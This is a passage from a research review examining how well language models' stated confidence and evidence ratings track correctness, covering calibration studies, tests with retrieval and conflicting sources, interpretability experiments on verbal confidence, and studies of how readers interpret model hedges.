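GPT-4o's main fault was leniency, since reviewers rated half the trials it called low risk as high risk. But its "high risk" rating was almost always right. The table gives an AUROC of about 0.74 (plausibly 0.63 to 0.86) for picking out the trials that reviewers rated high risk. A reviewer could learn something from these ratings, even though giving every trial the same rating would have been more accurate. GPT-4o did better on the narrower question of whether the randomisation was sound, with 78.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.54.

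Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, report more favourable results with the newer tool. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the tool's detailed questions about 40 trials in 1.9 minutes per trial, compared with 31.5 minutes for human reviewers, and its answers matched theirs 83.2% of the time. Some of its mistakes were strange. In one case it correctly quoted a sentence saying that a psychologist had generated the random list in Excel, then answered that the article gave no information about randomisation.

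Claude was worse at turning its answers into an overall rating. The tool has rules for this, and when the researchers themselves applied them to Claude's answers, agreement with the human reviewers on one group of 20 trials rose from 70% to 90%. But those reviewers had rated all 20 trials as high risk, so answering "high risk" every time would have scored 100%. In the other group, the researchers' own reviewers had chosen "some concerns" for 15 of 20 trials, so always giving that answer would have scored 75%. Claude agreed with them 65% of the time, with or without the rules.

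Results elsewhere vary widely. Nyrhi and colleagues mention one unreplicated study in which an earlier ChatGPT reached a kappa above 0.8 on a modified version of the older tool. *Can AI assess literature like experts?* compared ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 with human raters on four checklists for judging studies. Agreement was high overall and closest on the two checklists with the most clearly defined criteria.

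Newer models show a similar pattern. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* compared human experts' scores for 160 research abstracts with scores from ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models agreed moderately with the experts on overall quality and on specific content, but much less on subjective criteria. They agreed more with one another than with the experts, so getting the same evidence rating from three models is weaker confirmation than it seems.

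### Automating GRADE

*Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) describes a tool that uses a fixed algorithm to rate all the trials on a question together. On 115 Cochrane reviews, the tool gave the same grade as the human reviewers 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Agreement was higher than for the language models on single trials, but the tasks are too different to compare directly.

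The tool did best on the parts of GRADE that mainly involve counting. It was 97% accurate at judging whether there were enough participants and 90% accurate at judging how much results differed between trials. It was 73% accurate at judging risk of bias. The study advises against full automation because GRADE also requires understanding the context in which the evidence was produced.

The GRADE Working Group, which maintains the system, is building an official tool called GRADErater. According to *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026), it will use explicit decision rules under human oversight, with generative AI features to come later. *GUIDE* (2026) gives AI agents a larger role, including the GRADE assessment itself, but sends claims to experts when the certainty ratings differ. This check would miss a mistake that all the agents make.

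### Do models notice weak evidence?

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested whether models consider the quality of evidence when they draw conclusions. They wrote 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews and gave 24 models the studies behind each answer, in full where possible and otherwise as abstracts. For each question, the models had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. They could also answer that there was insufficient data, or that the effect was uncertain because the studies didn't allow a firm conclusion.

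The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers' conclusion 62.4% of the time. Across the models, accuracy rose steadily with the GRADE certainty the reviewers assigned. If a model could reproduce those ratings, they would be a useful guide to which of its conclusions were likely to be wrong.

Part of this pattern arises because the models rarely answered that an effect was uncertain, which is what reviewers often conclude when evidence is poor. The models tended to say "no difference" instead. One question was whether daily testing in British schools during the Covid-19 pandemic led to more infections than sending pupils home for ten days. The only study found no significant difference, but the Cochrane reviewers called the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the range of plausible effects was wide. DeepSeek V3 had the full article but answered "no difference"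 without mentioning either problem, and all 24 models got the question wrong.

Polzak and colleagues also found that models did much better when the individual studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 scored 92% when every study pointed to the review's answer and 41% when none did. They see this as a lack of scepticism, but the measure is partly circular. To decide whether a study agreed with the review, they had DeepSeek V3 answer the question from that study alone. In the 92% group, it had therefore already reached the review's answer from each study separately, so we would expect it to usually reach the same answer from all of them together.

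In a second version of the test, the prompt told the models to summarise each study's design and population and assign it a level of evidence before answering. Their accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. The prompt helped some of the weakest models, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20 points. A model can evidently grade a study without weighing it correctly in its conclusion.

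### What access to the evidence changes

A model would presumably rate evidence better with the full studies than with a single sentence. The cleanest test would give a model the same claims with and without the studies and hide the experts' grades. The climate test with search compared the same claims, but probably didn't hide the grades.

In a related comparison, Polzak and colleagues replaced the full articles with abstracts. DeepSeek R1 was 4.8 points more accurate with the full articles, and most of the other strong models also did better with them. Many weak models did worse, probably because they couldn't handle such long texts. HuatuoGPT-o1 70B, a medical model, was 24.8 points more accurate when it saw only the abstracts. These scores measured the accuracy of the models' conclusions, and the effect on evidence ratings could be different.

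A model that has the trial report can base its rating on details such as how the researchers randomised patients and how many dropped out. The better results on narrow questions suggest that models can often check these details. Their overall grades are less reliable, partly because they depend on how serious a flaw has to be before it lowers the grade, and human reviewers disagree about that too.

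People usually ask models to rate the evidence for a whole claim, which may rest on many studies. In the risk-of-bias tests, models graded only one trial at a time. Polzak and colleagues gave models all the relevant studies but scored only the conclusions the models reached. To combine the two approaches, researchers could give a model every study behind a Cochrane result, ask it for a GRADE rating and compare that with the reviewers' own. The review would have to be recent enough that the model couldn't have seen the published grade in training.

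## Tests with web search and retrieved documents

When a model searches the web, its confidence in its answer should rise if it finds a page that settles the question and fall if it finds nothing useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have matched the climate panel's labels simply by finding them online, so a high score with search doesn't prove that this happens. A better test is to change what a model retrieves and see whether its confidence changes too.

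### Does search make models overconfident?

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company. The revised study reports experiments from August 2026. Each model answered 783 short factual questions about events before its training ended, once without search and once with up to two searches. It also rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1.

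| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | ECE without search | ECE with search | Highest ECE possible from overconfidence, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 10 points | 17 points | 9.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 8 points | 21 points | 13.2 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 10 points | 27 points | 15.4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 14 points | 26 points | 25.3 points |

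Kale concludes that search made the models more accurate but inflated their confidence. The calibration figures don't support the claim about confidence. Overconfidence is greatest when a model gives every answer 100% confidence, and its ECE then equals its share of wrong answers. Sonnet got 13.2% of the questions wrong with search, so overconfidence alone could not push its ECE above 13.2 points, but the reported ECE is 21. The other three models' ECEs also exceed their error rates, though Haiku's does so only slightly.

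An ECE above the limit would normally mean that a model was underconfident about many of its answers, but underconfidence doesn't explain Sonnet's figures either. Kale reports a Brier score of 0.41 for Sonnet with search. With that accuracy and ECE, the score could be at most about 0.37 if Kale sorted the answers into the usual ten confidence bands. Kale doesn't say how many bands the study used, and the calibration figures may come from a different set of answers than the accuracy figures.

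Some of the accuracy figures conflict too. At 90.7% accuracy, GPT-5 would have made about 73 mistakes with search, but a breakdown covering only the questions on which it searched lists 131. Search very probably improved accuracy, since the gains were large for all four models, but we can't tell from these numbers whether it raised or lowered their confidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is a poor measure for this purpose. It can fall just because search makes a model more accurate, as an easier exam would, even if the model's confidence doesn't change.

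In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by looking only at questions that a model got wrong in every condition. They tested Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, in three conditions: answering from memory, using a tool explained in the prompt, and using the same tool after training that rewarded correct answers. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a program for running code for mathematics.

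| Questions | Tool | Confidence from memory | With tool, prompt only | With tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (people's Google searches) | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because a program often fails with a visible error message, whereas a search engine nearly always returns something. The model may then take getting any results as a sign that its answer is right. They didn't test this explanation directly, for instance by having the search engine return nothing. The increase from search was small when the model had only a prompt to go by, and confidence in the wrong answers was already very high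 without any tool.

The same researchers tested search-trained models on 1,000 factual questions, first with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and then with live web search. Qwen2.5 3B was right 35% of the time with the old Wikipedia and 76% with the web. If it was overconfident at every level, its accuracy and ECE imply average confidence of about 96% with the old Wikipedia and 97% with the web, so its confidence was hardly lower with the much poorer source. Qwen3 4B, a newer model of similar size, was right 42% of the time with the old Wikipedia and 85% with the web. It was also overconfident both times, but its average confidence was considerably lower with the old Wikipedia, at about 71% compared with 99% with the web.

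### Confidence at the end of a long search

Many research questions take dozens of searches, and the agent has to judge at the end whether it has found the answer. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this with BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are deliberately hard to find online. Two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, rated their confidence in each final answer from 0 to 100.

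Both models were badly overconfident. When the better one gave a confidence score of 90 to 94, it was right only 53% of the time. The ranking was still useful, because almost none of the answers scored below 70 were correct, and those scored above 95 were right more than twice as often as the average of roughly 30%.

Ou and colleagues used this ranking to make an agent start again whenever its confidence fell below a threshold chosen using other questions. With at most ten attempts per question, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy rose from 33.8% to 52.1%, and it made 3.8 attempts on average. Always making ten attempts and taking the most common answer gave an accuracy of only 47.5%. The scores were therefore good enough for choosing which answers to retry.

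The agents were prompted to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that they couldn't find one. A low score may therefore often have meant that the agent had found nothing and was guessing. Retrieval support is lowest in such cases, so a label that tracked retrieval support would also be low. But noticing an empty search is easier than telling a well-supported answer from a plausible wrong one. The agents seem to have struggled to make that distinction, since their answers were 53% accurate at 90 to 94 confidence.

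Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents shop in a simulated store, do household chores in a text-based simulation and use copies of real websites. GPT-5.1 was overconfident here too, on every set of tasks and with every prompt, with an ECE of 24 to 66 points.

Matsnev also found that a confidence score can appear excellent while containing almost no information about the agent's judgment. The agents gave a confidence at every step, and one way to score a whole attempt was to multiply these numbers. On the household tasks, this gave GPT-5.1 an AUROC of 0.91 with the simplest prompt. Replacing its confidence with random numbers gave 0.92, and a score of one divided by the number of steps gave 0.96. The multiplied score did well because it mostly reflected the length of an attempt, and long attempts usually failed.

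An evidence label could look good for the same reason. In Kale's data, which should be treated with caution, all four models were less accurate after two searches than after one. Sonnet's accuracy was 84% after one search and 52% after two. A label that dropped with each extra search would therefore partly separate right answers from wrong ones, even if the model never assessed the documents. Any test of an evidence label on a search agent should check whether the label predicts accuracy better than the number of searches does.

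### When the documents disagree

Researchers can learn what a model responds to by choosing the documents it sees. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) used 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered every question with neither page, with one of them, and with both in either order.

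Han and colleagues calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no", rather than asking the model to state it. Stated ratings could behave differently, since Zhang and colleagues found only a weak link between stated and calculated confidence in other open models. The table shows averages over the six models.

| Pages shown | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | What a label for retrieval support should be |
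|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 0.67 | 15 points | Lowest, since there is no support |
| Correct page | 92% | 0.81 | 6 points | High if the answer follows the page |
| Incorrect page | 43% | 0.48 | 46 points | High if the answer follows the page |
| Correct page, then incorrect | 83% | 0.75 | 8 points | Mixed |
| Incorrect page, then correct | 71% | 0.65 | 17 points | Mixed, as in the other order |

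The models answered 82% of the questions correctly without help, but the incorrect page lowered this to 43%, and their confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. The reported changes in confidence imply that average confidence was only about 5 points lower with the incorrect page than with the correct one, while accuracy was 49 points lower.

This is a serious failure if confidence is supposed to track truth. It may not be one if the label tracks support from the retrieved text, because an incorrect page fully supports an answer that follows it. The models were also prompted to answer from the text they were given. A single label can't show both that the answer matches the page and that the page is wrong.

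Conflicting pages are a better test of retrieval support. When a model has one page for "yes" and one for "no", neither answer has clear support, so a good label should drop well below its level with either page alone. Confidence dropped little. Adding the incorrect page to the correct one lowered it by 5 or 6 points, depending on the order. Adding the correct page to the incorrect one changed it by less than a point on average, although the pages contradicted each other just as much.

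Swapping the order of the pages, which shouldn't matter either, changed 11 to 25% of the answers, depending on the model. All six models were more accurate when the correct page came first, although the difference was small and possibly due to chance for the newest, Qwen3.5 9B. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3 8B answered "yes" with the correct page first and "no" with it second, and its confidence was close to 100% both times. A reader who saw only one of these answers couldn't tell from the confidence that the evidence was evenly split.

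### Irrelevant documents and misleading cues

A search often returns pages that neither support nor contradict the answer. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, tested this with several retrieval methods, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B. They turned eight sets of tasks into multiple-choice questions and measured uncertainty by how many options remained plausible. They set the cut-off for plausibility using other questions with known answers, so that it would keep the correct option about 90% of the time.

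Useful documents reduced uncertainty, measured by the average number of plausible options. On one set of questions about whether research papers supported a scientific claim, refuted it or left it open, accuracy rose from 45% to 70% with simple retrieval, and the average number of plausible options fell from 2.59 to 1.94.

The researchers then added ten irrelevant documents to the ten the system had retrieved. This made little difference on simple coding tasks, most of which the model could do without any documents. On two other sets of tasks, describing software changes and checking claims from conversations, most of the retrieval methods became less accurate and ruled out fewer options.

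The increase in uncertainty with worse documents may not mean that the model became less confident. If the questions used to set the cut-off contained the same irrelevant documents, the number of plausible options would have grown even if the model had made more mistakes with unchanged confidence, because the cut-off would have had to become looser to keep including the correct option.

A label for how well retrieved pages support an answer should stay the same when irrelevant pages are added, as long as the answer and the supporting page remain. It should fall to the lowest level if all the pages are irrelevant. Researchers need to test both cases, because a label that dropped whenever there were more documents would pass the second test but fail the first.

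Nguyen and colleagues also changed the model's apparent confidence without changing the documents. They showed the model its own earlier confidence in each option, but with the highest score and a lower one swapped. Most of the retrieval methods became less accurate and more uncertain. The documents still supported the same option, so the false scores should not have affected a label that tracked that support. A web page that contains the words "high confidence" might influence a model in a similar way, but the experiment didn't test this.

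### Do models weigh the quality of sources?

A rating could reflect how much support the documents provide but ignore where they come from. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether 13 open models take the source into account when two documents conflict. They used fictional people, companies and other subjects from an existing dataset, so the models couldn't already know the answers, and altered details to create the conflicts. For example, a model might see two tables with different nationalities for Sarah Kim, one attributed to a civil registry and the other to a social media user. The researchers measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer.

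All 13 models favoured information with a named source over information without one. Most also ranked source types sensibly, with government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. So the models can distinguish sources by quality to some extent, and this influences their answers.

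Repetition easily overturns this preference. When the social media user's table appeared twice under the same name, all the models switched to favouring it over the government's. The repetition moved the probabilities by 30 points on average, even though it added no new information. When the researchers instead named two different users above a single table, which is slightly better evidence, the models stayed with the government and the shift was only 6 points. The models responded more to how often the text appeared than to how many people vouched for it. On the web, this would favour a press release that many sites have copied.

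Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't fully restore the original ranking.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 combinations of model and comparison, the reply clearly contradicted the model's behaviour. A model may therefore rank its sources sensibly when asked but not follow that ranking when it answers a question, and its evidence labels could also fail to match how it used the evidence.

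Most of the models were also unlikely to treat a conflict as unresolved. When two values are equally plausible and no sources are given, the only reasonable reply is that the question can't be answered. When this was an option, eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and none was a frontier system, so newer models that do reason first may do better.

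A model that prefers good publishers can still cite the wrong source for the question. In an example from Kale's study, a model had to name the president of Mozambique in 1996. It answered Samora Machel and cited a 1975 New York Times article about the country's first president. The correct answer was Joaquim Chissano. A label based on the publisher would be high here, but a label for retrieval support should be low, because a 1975 article can't show who was president in 1996.

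### Evidence labels in research tools

A research assistant's evidence labels may come from the model that wrote the findings or from separate software. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, describe a system that uses separate software. A statistical filter keeps passages likely to come from the right document. A small classifier then estimates whether the answer agrees with them, based on how much weight the model gave each passage while writing.

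The filter worked well only when the search worked well. On one set of questions, it raised the share of answers judged consistent with the reference by about 6 points. On a set of financial questions, where the search often missed the right passage, it lowered that share by about 10 points. A score from such a system depends on the quality of the search as well as on the answer, so a user who sees only "high" or "low" can't tell whether the search or the answer went wrong.

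These experiments measured percentages that models stated, or probabilities that researchers calculated, mostly for questions with one short correct answer. None tested high, medium or low labels in a commercial research assistant. A research assistant's findings are often longer and rest on several sources, so its labels could be better or worse than these results suggest.

A company could test its labels on a few hundred findings by removing the supporting passage, as in the test with the Gleaner's report on the Marley museum. It could also swap in a passage on the same topic that doesn't answer the question, or add an equally good source that contradicts the original. If the finding stays the same, the label should drop after each of these changes. Adding a second copy of the same page should not raise it. People who read the documents without seeing the labels would also need to grade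 the support for each original finding, because a label can move in the right direction and still be too high.

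## Studies of model internals: where the stated rating comes from

When a model writes "Evidence: medium", the rating may reflect something the model has computed about the claim, or it may only be the kind of label people tend to write after such claims. The text can look the same either way, so researchers examine and alter the model's internal activations to find out which it is. This requires full access to the model, so nearly all the work is on open models, most of them small.

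### Probing, steering and ablation

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer updates a list of thousands of activations. Each update can use information from earlier tokens but not later ones.

*Probing* tests what information the activations contain. Researchers record the activations for a few thousand questions, along with the confidence the model stated each time. They then fit a simple formula, the probe, that predicts the stated confidence from a weighted sum of the activations. If the probe works on new questions, the activations contain that information, but the model may not be using it when it states its confidence.

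*Steering* tests whether changing a model's activations changes its rating. Researchers take the average activations for answers with high stated confidence and subtract the average for answers with low stated confidence. They then add this difference, called a direction, to the activations on a new question. If stated confidence rises when they add the direction and falls when they subtract it, the direction can influence the rating.

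*Ablation* tests whether the model's rating depends on what is stored in a particular place. Researchers replace the activations there with an average over many questions, which erases whatever was specific to the current question. In *patching*, they damage the input, restore the original activations in one place, and see how much of the original rating returns.

### A rating prepared before the request

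*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) used all of these methods on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, where the researchers work. They showed Gemma a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then asked it to choose one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings had an AUROC of 0.71.

The most informative result came from steering at the line break just after the answer, which moved the rating up and down. Gemma has not yet reached the request for a rating at that point, so if it worked out its confidence only on request, there would be no confidence signal there to steer. Steering at the line break worked best in layers 21 to 25 of 62, while steering at the end of the prompt, where Gemma produces the rating, worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

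The researchers also moved the line break's activations from a question with low confidence to one with high confidence. The second question's rating fell, although the question and its answer had not changed. In a version with a simple scale from 0 to 9, they blocked the direct path from the question and answer to the end of the prompt. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking the path from the line break to the end of the prompt changed about 21%.

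Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma forms an assessment while answering, stores it at the line break just after the answer and retrieves it when asked. Gemma probably stores it elsewhere too, because patching the line break recovered only 24% of the lost confidence. In Magistral Small, which reasons at length before answering, ablating the line break had no effect, apparently because the same information was also spread through the reasoning.

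"While answering" also goes slightly beyond the experiment, because Gemma was reading its answer back in a new prompt, introduced as "a question, together with an answer you previously provided". The researchers argue that reading an answer produces the same activations as writing it, but that is true only if all the earlier text is also the same, and Gemma had written its answers under a different prompt. The experiment shows that Gemma assesses an answer before it reaches the request for a rating, and it probably does the same when it writes one.

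The stored signal contained information beyond the probabilities of the answer's words. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The extra information didn't make the rating a better predictor of correctness than the average word probability, which had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.75. Some of the extra 38% could come from a habit, such as rating answers about films more highly than answers about chemistry.

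The rating leaves out part of what the model has computed, and some of that seems to be useful. In a follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found that the signal at the line break helped predict whether a model would detect its own error, even after accounting for its stated confidence. The signal also predicted which errors the model could correct, whereas stated confidence did not.

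The Gemma study also shows that probing isn't enough to establish what a model uses. Probes could read the stated confidence from the token after the line break, but steering there had no effect. The same caution applies to Tayebi Arasteh's probe for clinical evidence grades, since that study did not test whether the models used what the probe found.

### Accuracy and stated confidence at right angles

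Miao and Ungar (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted how often a model would get a question right in 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence it would state. Both probes worked, and in Qwen2.5 7B they explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in confidence.

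The weights in each probe define a direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, and is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to state its confidence accurately but does not use it.

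Two random directions in a space of thousands of activations are nearly always close to perpendicular, so this figure alone is weak evidence. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with about 79 for random sets. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96 to 99% of its explanatory power.

Even so, two things can be at right angles and still be related. On a graph of height against weight, the axes are at right angles, but taller people tend to be heavier. The strongest correlation between the two sets was weak, mostly 0.23 to 0.36 depending on the layer. When Miao and Ungar found the directions by subtracting averages, as in steering, the cosine similarity reached 0.26.

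It dropped as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination". But their prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Written reasoning therefore can't have caused the drop, although the change of prompt clearly mattered.

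The accuracy probe also read the activations before the model began its answer, so it could estimate how hard a question was for the model but not whether a particular answer was right. The simulation by Xia, Ulmer and colleagues showed that a rating based only on difficulty can look well informed.

### How both findings can be true

The two teams asked for confidence at different times. Gemma rated an answer already in its context. Miao and Ungar's models rated their chance of solving a problem that the prompt told them not to solve yet, so there was no assessment of an answer to retrieve. Gemma was also several times larger than those models.

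Kumaran and colleagues traced where the rating came from, while Miao and Ungar checked whether it was based on the same information as a prediction of accuracy. A rating can come from a real internal assessment even if that assessment is only moderately accurate.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, suggest what such an assessment may respond to. They looked for the circuit, meaning the components and the connections between them, that produces high confidence in wrong answers. Their main models were Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. They replaced wrong answers, such as a model's claim that Henry Feilden was an architect, with four kinds of alternative. They then measured how much Qwen's preference for high confidence scores over low ones fell, using the model's raw scores for possible next tokens.

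| Replacement | Example | Average fall in preference for high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | 8.5 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | 8.2 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | 7.7 |
| Unrelated answer | board game | 8.7 |

The correct answer lowered confidence about as much as "board game" did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit responds to the answer the model has committed to, whether or not that answer is correct. This fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models were much more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own. Only three of the ten most important components in Zhao and colleagues' circuit were also among the top ten for retrieving the fact.

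However, the researchers had selected cases in which the correct answer sharply lowered confidence. In the cases they set aside, where it raised confidence, they found a circuit whose top ten components were completely different. The models may therefore have one mechanism that favours their own answers and another that sometimes detects a correct one.

### Does confidence affect what a model does?

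If a rating were only imitation, there would be no particular reason to expect it to predict the model's other behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests whether ratings predict a model's decision to answer or decline. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, were given 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first with four options and then with a fifth that let them decline. They separately rated their original answers using the same ten phrases as in the other Gemma study.

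In all four models, the ratings helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after accounting for the probability it had given its chosen option and the question's difficulty. The ratings therefore seem to reflect something that also affects the model's decisions, although they were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

That something was not a very good guide to correctness. GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. The probabilities it gave its chosen options had an AUROC of 0.90. With an AUROC that high, declining the same number of questions, but choosing those with the lowest probabilities, would have given an accuracy of at least 81% on the rest. The prompt may have contributed, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option,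 though they all had one.

To test cause and effect, the researchers steered Gemma towards lower or higher confidence. It declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. The effect is large, but the method made some effect likely. The researchers had built the steering direction from the gap between Gemma's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to decline, so adding that direction could make Gemma decline less often even if it had nothing to do with a general sense of confidence.

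### Hedges, refusals and scores can disagree

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared three ways of expressing uncertainty in Qwen3 4B, using short stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil must be in the blue box. If it rules out only white, the model should be unsure. The right level of confidence depends entirely on the evidence in the text, so this test resembles an evidence rating more than a trivia quiz does.

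When the story left the matter open, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of its completions of sentences such as "The pencil…", where it could write "is" or "might be". The rate was 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as certain. But the scoring prompt was ambiguous. It asked how confident the model was about the answer to a yes-or-no question, so a model that was sure the question couldn't be settled might reasonably give a 5.

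Mazzaccara and colleagues then identified 20 features, or patterns of activation, that pushed the model towards words like "might". Suppressing them cut correct hedging from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the top 20 features for certainty left answers expressing certainty at 100%, so this model seems to be assertive by default and to hedge only when a small mechanism is active. Tripling the strength of the hedging features corrected about 94% of the errors in wording and 30 of the 82 errors where the model should have said "I don't know", but only one of the 241 errors in scores.

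The same internal change can therefore affect a model's hedges and its scores very differently. None of these experiments tested high, medium or low ratings of evidence, which might behave like either one.

Scores from small models may also vary too little to be informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give a score close to the maximum more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage. Frontier models whose ratings vary more may produce them differently, but outside researchers usually can't examine those models' activations.

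### Confidence language in the training data

Another way to look for imitation is to trace ratings back to the training data. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) did this in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, mainly with OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. For each question, they retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the confidence request and the model's reply. They estimated each document's influence by checking whether training on it would change the model in a similar way to training on the full exchange.

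A document about the subject had more influence than one about confidence in 44% of comparisons for OLMo2 13B, 59% for OLMo2 7B and 54% for the older OLMo 7B. These percentages are converted from the ratios the researchers report. They suggest that OLMo2 13B, the largest model, may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

The evidence for this is thin. All three figures are fairly close to half, and searching by shared words misses relevant documents that use different ones. When the researchers left the model's rating out of the calculation, the figure for the largest model hardly changed, at 43%. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means the method mostly measures what influenced the rest of the exchange and reveals little about why the model chose 0.9 rather than 0.3.

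Even a clear result would not settle whether the ratings are empty imitation. A model learns phrases like "almost certain" from existing writing, as people do, but it could still learn to use them when its internal assessment is high.

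## Experiments with readers: how the labels are understood and misread

A rating can reflect something real inside a model and still mislead its reader. The example of 300 labelled answers relied on the assumption that readers would take "high" to mean 90%. Researchers have asked real readers what such labels mean to them.

### What people learn from a model's explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge a model's answers from its wording alone. 301 Americans each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions were hard enough that most people could add little from their own knowledge. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which was calculated from the probabilities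 it assigned and hidden from the readers.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models gave by default.

| Model and questions | AUROC of internal confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but very little of that information reached the readers. Readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were. The choice of questions may explain some of this. The researchers spread the questions evenly over the range of internal confidence, so many were questions on which confidence was low, and the models got only 50 to 63% right. Readers who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been too optimistic. The even spread probably also made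 internal confidence look better at separating right answers from wrong ones than it would in ordinary use.

For the second experiment, the researchers told the models to write as if they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", at three different lengths. The shortest version was a single sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." GPT-3.5's short explanations typically had 34 words and its long ones 115. The 179 readers' estimates rose with each step in stated confidence, but readers also trusted longer explanations more. They were no better at spotting wrong answers with the long explanations (AUROC 0.54) than with the single sentence (0.57). A long, fluent paragraph could therefore make readers trust a claim more, whatever label follows it.

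Both AUROCs are low partly because the wording was unrelated to the model's internal confidence. To see how readers might do with wording that matched confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the estimates where the two happened to match, such as "not sure" on a question where internal confidence was low. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones, although the model's internal confidence generally remained better calibrated. But no reader used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who had learned that a system's hedges were reliable might pay more attention to them than these readers did.

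Better estimates did not make people's own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Matched wording didn't raise their accuracy either, because knowing that an answer is doubtful only helps people who can find a better one. Outside an experiment, people can often look for one, so a good label could be more useful than this result suggests.

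### When there is no label

Researchers can isolate the effect of a hedge by hiding the answer. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) did this in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They gave bilingual people difficult geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, and showed them only the beginning of a model's reply, such as "I think it's…". The participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. They did this in English and in French, German, Japanese or Mandarin.

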